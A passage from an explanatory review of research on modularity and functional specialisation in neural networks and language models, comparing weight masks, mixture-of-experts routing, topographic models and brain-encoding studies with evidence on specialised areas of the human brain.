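| All except those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% |

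The network had learned addition twice, in mostly separate weights. The result was even clearer in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. When the weights for a + b were removed, its accuracy fell to 2% on that sum but stayed at 100% on the other.

They then trained a network to either add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. Sharing therefore depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on whether the function was the same. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because the network must bring numbers from different places to the same adder without changing their format, and ordinary weights tend to transform them.

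The same problem appeared with simple commands such as "jump twice". The researchers trained a network on all the commands, then trained a mask on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The mask removed almost half of the output weights for jumping. The network evidently used extra weights for combinations, even though the same rules applied to them.

A mask can mislead in the same way as a powerful probe, because choosing which weights to keep is a form of learning. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues showed that a well-chosen mask can make even an untrained network classify digits far better than chance. The inverted masks are more convincing because they show what the network loses without the selected weights.

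These networks were small, and the lack of reuse may not extend to large language models. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so it doesn't have to learn addition again for each position in a sentence. Merullo and colleagues also found attention heads that are used in two different tasks, which is evidence of some reuse across tasks.

### Skill communities in Llama models

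"Community" is another name for a cluster in a graph, but the graph's edges needn't represent wiring. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) studied two Llama models and Vicuna, a related model. The paper's "modules" are whole weight matrices, such as the one that produces an attention layer's queries. The models have about 7 billion parameters each, and a single matrix has millions of weights.

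They linked these matrices in three steps:

1. ChatGPT 3.5 listed the skills needed for up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets.
2. A pruning method estimated which matrices mattered most for each dataset.
3. Combining the two gave every matrix a score for every skill, and two matrices received a strong link if they had high scores for the same skills.

For example, if one matrix scores 0.9 for reasoning and 0.1 for memory, and another scores 0.8 and 0.2, their link is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A standard algorithm then sorted the matrices into communities by looking for divisions with high modularity. Two matrices can therefore belong to the same community without being directly connected.

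The communities had different mixtures of skills, but skills that relied on similar matrices didn't fall into the usual psychological categories, such as memory or social cognition. The communities also had many links between them. The researchers measured this with the participation coefficient. To calculate it for a node, take the share of the node's links that goes to each community, square each share, add the squares, and subtract the total from 1. Neuron A in the four-neuron example has 80% of its edge strength inside its own group and 20% outside, so its coefficient is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. A node with all its links in one community would score 0.

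If the communities were functional modules, training only the matrices associated with a skill might be an efficient way to improve it. Bhandari and colleagues compared this with training a random set of the same size and with training every matrix. The skill's matrices changed the most during training but gave no clear advantage in accuracy over the random set, and training every matrix worked best.

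The communities are therefore a poor guide to where to train. They could still indicate where existing skills are, since a model can learn to do something with weights it didn't previously use for that purpose. (The experiments on editing facts had the same difficulty.) Removing each community and measuring the loss across skills would be a more direct test of where those skills are.

### Branches and experts

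Some networks are divided into parts before training begins. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced the image classifier AlexNet in 2012. It was too large for one graphics processor, so they split most of its layers into two tracks that exchanged information only at certain points. In the first layer, one track learned mostly edge and pattern detectors that ignored colour, while the other learned mostly colour detectors. This happened in every training run, whatever the starting weights, although the two tracks sometimes swapped roles.

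The wiring may explain this. The second layer of each track could read only from the first layer of the same track, so two detectors that were useful in combination had to be on the same side.

In 2021, Voss and colleagues described similar branch specialisation in InceptionV1, where some layers consist of parallel branches. Related neurons, such as those for curves, tended to be in one branch. In layers without branches, the weights also showed traces of a division by properties such as colour. Branches may therefore make an existing tendency to specialise stronger and easier to see.

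Mixture-of-experts models take the separation further. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025), a survey, describes their two main parts: several expert networks and a gating network, or router, that chooses which experts process each input. If E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is the weight the router gives it, the layer's output is

y = Σ g_i(x) E_i(x)

with the sum taken over the chosen experts only. In most such language models, the experts replace an MLP layer, and the router makes a new choice for every token. This allows a model to have many more parameters without using all of them on each token.

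The survey compares this arrangement to the brain's specialised regions. But the architecture only guarantees that the experts are separate, and training determines what each one does. Developers also commonly add a penalty for uneven use of the experts, which discourages sending all the text on a common subject to one expert.

"Mixtral of Experts" (2024) describes a language model that has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. The paper reports little specialisation by topic. The router chose experts in similar proportions for biology, philosophy and scientific papers. Its choices depended more consistently on the form of the text, such as the indentation in computer code.

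Meaning may matter more to the choice of experts in larger models. In 2025, Olson and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1, which chooses 8 of 256 experts for each token in most layers. They reported that two uses of a word shared more experts when the sense was the same than when it differed. The word is the same in both cases, so token type can't explain the difference.

Language also affects which experts a model uses. Bandarkar and colleagues reported in 2025 that several models routed different languages differently in early and late layers, and more similarly in the middle. Ordinary transformers also process languages more similarly in their middle layers. So what an expert specialises in can depend on its layer. An expert in an early layer might respond to particular tokens or languages, and one in the middle to meanings or tasks.

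Developers can also choose the specialisations themselves. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) divide the layers of a pretrained language model into four expert modules that correspond to networks in the human brain, then use a further training curriculum to make each module specialise. They report that removing an expert substantially reduces performance, and that the model matches or outperforms comparable ones on reasoning tests, including school mathematics. The second result suggests that the division needn't make a model less capable.

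To check the experts' roles, the researchers borrowed localisers from neuroscience. The language localiser consistently picked out units in the Language expert, and the one for demanding reasoning picked out mainly the Logic expert. The localiser for reasoning about other people's minds failed to identify the Social expert, and AlKhamissi and colleagues think their test set was probably too small. The successful tests confirm only that the training produced the intended roles, not that a model would divide itself this way without being trained to.

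### Why modules might form without being built in

One proposal is that modules form when goals change but share subgoals. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon used simulated evolution to design small logic circuits with two pairs of inputs. One goal was to detect whether the inputs differed in both pairs, and the other was to detect whether they differed in at least one. When the goal switched every few generations, the circuits evolved a separate part to compare each pair, so only the final step had to change. With a fixed goal, the circuits were much less modular.

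Networks trained by gradient descent don't necessarily reuse their parts when tasks share subgoals. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit tasks that differed only in how the pixels were rearranged. The network could have learned a new first layer for each task and reused the rest, but it shared few weights between tasks until it began to run out of free ones. They froze the weights of earlier tasks, so this isn't a direct test of evolution with alternating goals.

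Modules can also form when the goal never changes, if connections are penalised. In 2013, Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved networks to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of a tiny artificial retina. Networks selected only for performance were tangled, but those also selected for fewer or shorter connections became more modular and often processed the two sides separately.

In 2023, Liu, Gan and Tegmark adapted this idea to ordinary training with a method they call brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position in space and penalises strong connections between distant neurons. Networks trained this way on tasks such as calculating several independent formulas separated into visible parts.

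Penalising the size of weights without giving neurons positions in space has less predictable effects. Filan and colleagues tried L1, a common penalty that pushes many weights to zero. In pruned networks trained to calculate many polynomials at once, the n-cut was 6.67, compared with 8.47 after shuffling. On handwritten digits, it was 10.06, compared with 2.72 after shuffling. The 2.72 may partly be an artefact, because shuffling a matrix with few large weights can leave fragments that are easy to cut off. But penalising large weights clearly doesn't produce modules in every task.

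The structure of the task could explain some of the difference. Filan and colleagues placed two digits side by side and trained a network to give the last digit of their sum. The network can process each side separately before combining the results. After pruning, its n-cut was 8.46, compared with 9.18 after shuffling. The gap was much smaller (8.92 compared with 9.04) when both sides always showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. But with pictures of clothing, the two versions of the task differed little.

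Mixing different types of input didn't make a network more clusterable. The researchers trained one on both digits and pictures of vertical lines to be counted, expecting it to form a separate region for each, but its n-cut was between those of networks trained on only one of the two. Learning did matter, because networks that couldn't learn the labels of random images showed no relative clusterability, while networks that memorised a smaller random set did.

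Activity can use up resources, just as connections can. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and it saves some by using only a small group of neurons for each task. Han and colleagues point out that functional specialisation appears in language models even though nothing in their training objective penalises active neurons, so it doesn't require a penalty on activity. Penalties on weights could still play a role, because language models are usually trained with weight decay.

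Whether an activity cost favours separate neurons can depend on which combinations of variables occur. Dorrell and colleagues worked this out for simple networks whose neurons can't have negative activity. Suppose two neurons must represent variables x and y. They can represent one variable each, or one can represent a multiple of x + y and the other a multiple of x − y. Each neuron also needs a constant large enough to keep its activity from falling below zero. If we measure the cost by the average total of the squared activities, the cheaper choice depends on the data:

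| Combinations of x and y that occur equally often | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, both variables can be at their lowest together, so a neuron for x + y needs a large constant. In the second row this never happens, so a smaller constant is enough and mixing becomes more efficient. The variables are uncorrelated in both rows, so correlation alone isn't enough to predict whether modules will form. Dorrell and colleagues derived exact conditions for simple linear networks and found that the same principle helped to predict the behaviour of some nonlinear ones.

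In 2024, Johnston and Fusi studied networks that had to respond to the same variables in different ways depending on the context. The networks formed modules, with separate groups of neurons for different contexts, even without a penalty on wiring. This happened only when the inputs were low-dimensional, meaning that they didn't already represent many combinations of the variables separately. When the inputs did, the networks could solve the same task with mixed neurons.

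Han and colleagues instead favour interference between tasks as the explanation. Suppose arithmetic improves when a shared weight increases, while grammar improves when it decreases. Each update for one task then undoes some of what the network learned for the other. Separate weights avoid this conflict. Separation can also help while the model is running. To predict the next word of a detective novel, a model may have to keep track of motives, physical clues and sentence structure at once, and overlapping representations could corrupt one another.

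Han and colleagues propose this plausible explanation for their results but don't test it. A direct test would vary how much the tasks conflict during training and check whether the amount of specialisation changes with it. Interference also can't easily explain the network that learned addition twice, because both sums needed the same function. There, separate inputs and outputs seem to have been enough to keep the weights apart.

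## Comparison with the brain

Han and colleagues sorted 46 tasks by the brain network they expected each task to engage, and the tasks formed much the same groups inside the language models. They argue from this match that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. The argument depends partly on what is modular in the brain, which neuroscientists have disputed for decades.

### Modules and specialised areas

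The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the strictest account of modularity in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A module in his sense handles one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and is "encapsulated", meaning it can't use the person's other knowledge. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer, and it still looks longer after you have measured both. Fodor thought perception and language worked this way but general reasoning did not, since any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other.

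Most neuroscientists now claim only that brain areas are functionally specialised. A specialised area responds much more to one kind of task than to others, and damage to it mainly harms that kind of task. Such an area is close to a functional module as defined earlier, and it doesn't have to be encapsulated. Three of the four domains in the 46-task study are forms of reasoning, where Fodor expected no modules, so the study can't support his theory. Neurons that all read from the same residual stream are also unlikely to be encapsulated.

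The best-known specialised area is for faces. In 1997, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun scanned 15 people with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. In 12 of them, a patch of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, was more active for faces than for common objects. It also responded more to faces than to scrambled faces, houses or hands.

Haxby and colleagues challenged this view in 2001. They showed six people faces, cats, houses and several kinds of object, then compared the whole pattern of brain activity for each category in one half of the data with the patterns in the other half. From these patterns, they could identify the right category in 96% of pairwise comparisons. Accuracy barely fell when they left out the places that responded most strongly to that category. They concluded that representations of faces and objects are widely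 distributed and overlap.

Both findings can be true because Haxby's analysis, like a probe, shows that information about faces can be read outside the face area, but not that the brain uses it there. Intervention experiments support specialisation. In 2009, Pitcher and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to three nearby areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies and objects respectively. Pulses to each area made people worse at telling apart items in that area's category, but not in the other two. Recordings from monkeys also support specialisation. Tsao and colleagues reported in 2006 that 97% of the visually responsive neurons in one face patch responded much more strongly to faces than to other objects.

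### Networks for language and reasoning

The four domains in the 46-task study correspond to larger networks, each spread over several areas:

- The language network, in the frontal and temporal lobes and usually on the left, responds more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. It responds weakly to arithmetic.
- The multiple-demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes, becomes more active as many different tasks get harder. Arithmetic, logic and reading computer code all engage it.
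- The theory-of-mind network responds when people reason about what someone else believes. Its usual test compares stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, which need similar logic but no mind-reading.
- The intuitive-physics network responds more when people judge which way a tower of blocks will fall than when they judge the blocks' colours.

Brain damage gives the best evidence that the brain handles language separately from other kinds of thought. In 2005, Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The men couldn't reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man", but they could still tell 52 − 11 from 11 − 52 and solve both.

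Critics mostly dispute whether the language network is a single system and where its borders lie. Matchin and Hickok argued in 2020 that its frontal and temporal parts handle different aspects of grammar, a difference that a simple comparison of sentences with made-up words would miss. Huth and colleagues found in 2016 that the meaning of a story affects activity across much of the cortex, on both sides. The borders of the reasoning networks are also uncertain, because the intuitive-physics areas overlap with the multiple-demand network.

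### Concept cells, mixed selectivity and a hub

A brain area can be specialised without its individual cells being specialised, but in 2005 Quian Quiroga and colleagues found some highly selective cells while recording from people with epilepsy. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. These "concept cells" resemble CLIP's spider neuron, but they aren't grandmother cells in the extreme sense. The researchers later estimated that each cell probably responds to 50 to 150 different things, and that up to a couple of million cells respond to any one thing.

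Other neurons respond to combinations. Suppose a monkey must press a lever when two cues, x and y, match, and each cue is either 0 or 1. With one neuron for each cue, no weighted sum of the two can separate matches from mismatches. Adding a third neuron that is active only when both cues are 1 makes this possible, because 1 − x − y + 2xy equals 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Neuroscientists call this kind of response nonlinear mixed selectivity. In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues found a great deal of it in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task, and its benefit largely disappeared on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. A brain area can therefore specialise in demanding tasks while its neurons mix the details.

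The hub-and-spoke theory tries to explain how the brain combines knowledge of a concept from different areas. "Spokes" near the sensory and motor areas represent what a duck looks like, how it sounds and how it moves, and a hub in the anterior temporal lobes links them. The main evidence is semantic dementia, which damages these lobes and gradually erodes knowledge of concepts, whether patients see a picture, hear a sound or read a word. Other researchers think that several areas do the linking. The shared middle layers of language models, called the "semantic hub" in an earlier section, have a similar function to the proposed brain hub. However, they are a stage in a sequence of layers, and damage to them would affect almost everything the model does.

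### Where the comparison breaks down

| | Human brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of measurement | Usually an fMRI voxel, a small block containing hundreds of thousands of neurons | A single neuron, attention head or feature |
| Position | Neighbouring neurons often do similar work | The order of neurons in a layer has no meaning |
| Connections | Long fibres take up space and energy | A connection costs the same between any two neurons |
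| Recurrence | Activity circulates in loops | Each token passes through the layers once, although the model reads its own output |
| Energy | More activity uses more energy | The training objective puts no price on activity |
| Damage | Imprecise and often permanent, with some recovery | Precise, reversible and repeatable |

The difference in units matters most for the modularity claim. The top neurons that Han and colleagues found for one task make up 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons and are mixed in with the neurons for other tasks in the same layers. A block of 100,000 neurons chosen at random would contain about 100 of them. A scanner that averaged over the block, as fMRI does, would barely detect the module. Conversely, a voxel that responds most strongly to faces might contain many neurons that don't.

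Connections seem to be a better guide to function in the brain than in the networks of the previous section. In a 2016 study, Saygin and colleagues scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The pattern of connections at five predicted where an area for written words would appear by eight.

People also have time to recover from brain damage. Han and colleagues mention patients who lost a whole hemisphere to surgery in early childhood and developed close to normal abilities with the other. An ablated model does not recover unless researchers retrain it, so the two kinds of damage test somewhat different things.

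### Faces and objects in a trained network

Networks can show whether learning would produce a face area without any biology. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues trained convolutional networks to identify faces, to classify objects, or to do both. A network trained on only one task learned features that worked poorly for the other. The network trained on both did well on each, although nothing in its design separated the two tasks.

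The researchers then removed the units that mattered most for each task. In the middle and later layers, removing the face units mainly harmed face recognition, and removing the object units mainly harmed object recognition. The network processed faces and objects together in its early layers and then in two partly separate systems, much as the visual cortex seems to. It also separated other visual categories to varying degrees.

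This is good evidence that optimising for both tasks can produce specialisation without evolution or pressure to save energy. But the tasks differed in more than their subject, since the network had to tell individual faces apart but sort objects into kinds. A network that had to identify individual dogs and sort human faces by age might specialise differently.

### Giving units a place

The face units in that network form no patch, because its units have no meaningful position. Topographic models assign each unit a place on a flat sheet and add a second term to the training objective:

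L = L_task + α L_spatial

The spatial term rewards units for responding similarly when they are close together, and α sets its weight. One common version is

L_spatial = ½ (1 − corr(r, p))

where r lists the correlations between the responses of pairs of units, and p lists how near the units in each pair are.

For example, let units A, B and C sit in a row, one step apart. The response correlation is 0.6 for A and B, 0.6 for B and C, and 0 for A and C. The two similar pairs are neighbours, so corr(r, p) is 1 and the loss is 0. If B and C swap places, A and B are now two steps apart, corr(r, p) falls to −0.5 and the loss rises to 0.75. Real units can't swap places, but training can lower the loss by changing what they respond to. The term is a stand-in for a penalty on long connections, since neurons that do similar work often need to exchange information.

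The first successes came in vision. TDANN (Margalit and colleagues, 2024) developed smooth maps of edge orientation in an early layer and, in a late layer, patches for categories such as faces. TopoLM (Rathi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a language model, which developed clusters that responded more strongly to sentences than to made-up words, and separate clusters for nouns and verbs. Both models used a separate sheet for each layer.

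In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues put all the layers on one sheet. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that accepts images, sound and text, and inserted a trainable matrix after each layer to map that layer's activations to fixed places on the sheet. They then used the spatial term to train the resulting model, Topo-Omni, on about 4,500 videos, with the original model's outputs as targets.

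To find clusters, they used localisers from brain imaging. They measured selectivity as d′, the difference between a unit's average responses to two kinds of input divided by their typical spread:

| Localiser | Selectivity (d′) |
|---|---|
| Sentences against made-up words | 1.39 |
| Arithmetic against questions about stories | 0.54 |
| Faces against objects | 0.36 |
| Scenes against objects | 0.21 |
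| False beliefs against outdated photographs | 0.15 |

If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 0.15 means that the two curves overlap by about 94%, compared with 49% for the language units. The theory-of-mind cluster is therefore much weaker than it might look from the map's bright colours. The face cluster is more convincing. Its average responses to ten kinds of stimulus correlated at 0.88 with those of the human face area, although the human data came from only six people.

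Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision encoder reduced face identification almost to zero, while the model could still recognise bodies, scenes and objects. Pushing 15% of those units towards "face" made the model report a face for nearly every stimulus. Pushing units for other categories in the same way had much weaker effects.

The spatial term seems to have gathered these units together more than it created them. A version of the model without the term matched the human response profiles about equally well. The large-scale layout was also partly built in, because the vision and audio encoders were placed side by side, with the language module above them. Visual localisers applied to the whole sheet also picked out regions in the language module. The early visual maps lacked the pinwheel patterns found in the cortex.

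In earlier topographic models, the maps came with lower task performance or a poorer match to brain data. Topo-Omni apparently avoided both problems. It answered 43.8% of questions correctly on a test combining images, sound and text, compared with 43.7% for the version without the spatial term. The two also predicted human brain activity almost equally well in 12 visual areas. Training on the original model's own outputs probably helped, so a network trained from scratch might not avoid these problems.

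AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the model to look for brain areas that nobody had described. The model predicted clusters for animals and natural landscapes, and people watching matching video clips showed activity in the right prefrontal cortex. These predictions rest on one dataset, and the study did not test whether the areas help people recognise animals or landscapes.

### Predicting brain activity

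An encoding model predicts brain activity from a network's activity. People listen to stories in a scanner, and researchers run the same stories through a language model and save one layer's activation vector f for each word. After allowing for the delay in blood flow, they fit a weighted sum for every voxel v:

ŷ_v = w_v · f + b_v

They then test the prediction on stories not used for fitting, and usually report its correlation with the real activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.31 for the best layers of GPT-2 XL, which means their predictions accounted for about a tenth of the variation. Some of the remainder is noise that no model could predict. Layers near or somewhat before the middle did best, as in many earlier studies.

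An encoding model is a probe that predicts a voxel's activity from a layer's activations, so an accurate prediction shows only that the layer contains information related to that activity. The brain and the network could compute that information in different ways.

A language model's success at predicting brain activity may not even depend on information about language. Brain activity measured by fMRI changes slowly, so readings two seconds apart are similar. Suppose a researcher trains a model on data that includes readings 9 and 11, then tests it on reading 10. A model given only the time of each reading can predict reading 10 quite well by averaging readings 9 and 11. As Samuel Nastase explains in *Open reviews* (2025), shuffling readings into training and test sets causes this leak. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) found that, with shuffled data, a simple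 feature based on closeness in time predicted brain activity better than language models did. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, a later and broader analysis by the same group, covers three widely used datasets. It found that position and word rate predicted brain activity about as well as trained language models did, and fully accounted for the success of untrained ones.

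*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) used a much stricter standard. To pass, a model had to beat controls such as time-shifted features, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brain areas, lose accuracy when a relevant mechanism was removed, and come close to the agreement between brain measurements. None of the 146 comparisons passed. Repeated recordings from one dataset passed the test for patterns of similarity, so the analysis could detect some real structure. But recordings from different people in another dataset failed the same test, so a model's failure there is only weak evidence against alignment. The paper is a single-author preprint that reanalyses processed data, and requiring a model to meet every criterion makes failure likely.

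Other work suggests that the correspondence is real but hard to interpret. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models predicted brain activity in Mandarin, English and French. Neither the predictability of words nor the compression of information explained which layers predicted it best. The paper suggests that stable word meanings, shared by brains and models, may account for much of the match. In vision, *Only Brains Align with Brains* examined how similar each brain area is to the others. The overall pattern of similarities was very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce it.

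*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well. The models lost linguistic ability, especially in tasks on meaning and grammar, so whatever the encoding models detect seems to matter. The paper concludes that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence, but a weaker claim would explain the result. If the brain and the models both represent word meanings, a procedure that scrambles those meanings in the models would worsen both their brain predictions and their performance on language tasks.

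### Specialised models and sparse features

Encoding studies usually compare one model with the whole brain. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead made six "experts" from each of three base models, one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content. They made one set of experts by adding instructions to the prompt and another by further training. For each brain region matched to one of these types of content, they then ranked the six experts by how well they predicted activity inside the region relative to activity outside it.

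A region's matching expert would have an average rank of 3.5 by chance. For Llama 3 with prompts, the average was 1.94 in three people who had listened to many stories and 3.08 in a group of 49. The matching experts ranked better than chance across all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 12.

The effects are tiny in absolute terms. Averaged over all participants, a matching expert's correlation with brain activity was only about 0.001 higher than the other experts'. Specialising Llama also barely changed its accuracy over the whole brain. But the regional pattern is unlikely to be an accident, because control models trained on pirate English and similar styles changed almost four times as much as the experts did and did not show the same pattern.

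Sourati and colleagues suggest that a prompt amplifies structure the model already has. This is plausible, but that structure could be topics. A social expert may represent the people in a story more strongly, and a social brain region may respond more to passages about people, even if the model does nothing resembling theory of mind. In seven of nine comparisons, the prompted experts outperformed models given only a list of words from the domain, so vocabulary doesn't explain the whole effect.

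Guo and colleagues compared cortical areas with individual types of SAE feature. GPT-4 and human annotators sorted the features of GPT-2 XL into types such as semantic and syntactic. Semantic features alone achieved 94% of the full set's correlation with brain activity, but random features with the same total variance achieved 70%, because many features carry related information.

In their more interesting test, which concerned location, they used three earlier programmes of brain research to predict which of five areas should respond to each of five kinds of meaning, such as concrete objects, emotions or places. They predicted ten of the 25 possible combinations. Seven combinations were statistically significant, including six of the predicted ones. The probability of at least six correct predictions by chance is 0.7%. However, the details need checking, because the paper lists eight combinations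 as examples of the seven significant ones, and all eight are among the ten predicted.

One paper interprets its results as support for the hub-and-spoke theory, with concrete and spatial meaning as spokes and social meaning as part of a hub in the inferior frontal cortex. But the theory places its hub in the anterior temporal lobes, so the results fit it only loosely.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) found much less division within the core language network. Eight people heard 200 sentences in a high-resolution scanner, and the researchers predicted their brain responses from SAE features of Gemma-2-2b. They then reused the features chosen for one voxel to predict another. The average score was 0.51 when both voxels were in the same language region and 0.50 when they were in different ones. The regions therefore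 seem to draw on the same set of features, though the frontal regions mostly tracked how unexpected the words were and the temporal regions responded more to content.

These studies conflict less than they first appear to. Guo and colleagues included two regions outside the five in the second study, the angular gyrus and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. Regions can also share features while weighting them differently. Lepori and colleagues also found a sharp division outside the core language network. In five of the eight people, voxels that responded to features about people and relationships clustered near the left temporoparietal junction, part of the theory-of-mind network. Of these voxels, 80% lay in the expected area, compared with 23% of other voxels that the same features predicted well.

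Most of the useful features were very general, such as one for scenery. This may be partly due to the scanner, because a voxel that averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons would blur finer distinctions. *SAEs-BrainMap* reports that SAE features of image models can also be matched to visual areas. Neither kind of match shows that the model uses the feature, or that the brain uses it in the same way.

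### The convergence argument

In biology, a trait that evolves separately in distant species is probably a good solution to a shared problem. Bats and whales both developed echolocation, for example. Han and colleagues apply this reasoning to brains and language models, and their argument has four steps:

1. Human brains are modular.
2. Large language models are modular in the same way.
3. The two arose under different pressures.
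4. Modularity is therefore likely to be a general property of intelligent systems.

The first premise is sound if "modular" means functionally specialised. Evidence from brain damage and brain stimulation supports it for faces and language. It is less certain for the reasoning networks, because their areas overlap. If "modular" is meant in Fodor's sense, the premise is false for reasoning.

Large models group related tasks, most clearly for language, but the evidence that they do so in the same way as the brain is weaker. Hanna and colleagues found a much fainter division in smaller models. Although computer code looks like a language, large models group it with arithmetic. This is a notable similarity to the brain, where reading code engages the multiple-demand network more than the language network.

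However, the multiple-demand network responds to many kinds of difficult task, not just formal reasoning, and Woolgar and colleagues found in 2010 that damage to it lowers problem-solving ability in general. Disturbing the formal-reasoning neurons in the models, by contrast, hardly affected physical or social tasks. If those neurons were the counterpart of the multiple-demand network, disturbing them should have impaired performance on these tasks too, at least on difficult questions.

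The researchers also acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. They assigned these tasks to brain networks based on what each network generally does. For those tasks, they are therefore comparing a model with a prediction about brains.

Another problem is that Han and colleagues picked tasks from four domains that neuroscience already separates, so the clear gaps between groups may partly reflect gaps in their selection. Similarly, if you pick eight towns near Paris and eight near Rome, any clustering method will find two groups, whatever lies between them. The result is still informative, because the models' groups might not have matched the four domains at all, but it can't show that these domains are the natural boundaries within the models. A fairer test would sample tasks broadly, including ones that fall between domains, and compare the models'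 groups with brain scans of people doing the same tasks.

Part of the third premise is convincing. Language models have no energy to save, and their training differs greatly from evolution and from a child's development.

Language models and brains develop under different pressures, but they aren't independent, because the models learn from text that people wrote. Echolocation in bats and whales is more informative because neither learned it from the other. People write separate books on arithmetic, physics and other people's feelings, partly because of how they think and teach, and a model could absorb those divisions from its data. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations between models and brains appear only for models trained on human language. That result concerns representations, not modules, but it suggests that the training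 data are an important source of the resemblance.

Training on human text doesn't make the result trivial. A network could learn the same text with thoroughly mixed neurons, and GPT-2 learned from human text without developing separate reasoning domains. Han and colleagues attribute the separation to interference between tasks, which would affect brains and models alike. If they are right, the convergence comes from a shared pressure, as convergent evolution usually does. It is harder to tell whether the interference comes from the tasks themselves or from the way people write about them.

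*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader claim, based on 630 models, that AI and the brain show convergent evolution. More capable models had activity more similar to the brain's. The correlation between capability and similarity was 0.89 across 36 language models and 0.53 across 594 vision models. During training, similarity also rose before performance did. But the people in the scanner were looking at photographs while the language models processed captions, and the 36 language models included related ones from the same families. Better models may be more similar to the brain simply because they capture more of what a picture shows, which wouldn't require the two to be organised alike.

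Dobs and colleagues' networks depend less on human thought because they learned from photographs. People still took the photographs, chose the two tasks and wrote the labels, but the physical differences between faces and other objects don't come from human writing. Their result covers two visual tasks and isn't direct evidence about language or reasoning.

Even if all three premises are granted, two kinds of system are a small sample, and one learned from the other's writing. Finding modules in capable systems also doesn't show that capability requires them. To test that, researchers would need to train models of the same size on the same data, vary how modular they are, and see whether the less modular ones learn worse. They could also look for the same divisions in agents that learn in simulated worlds without human text, or in animals such as octopuses, whose brains evolved separately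 from ours.
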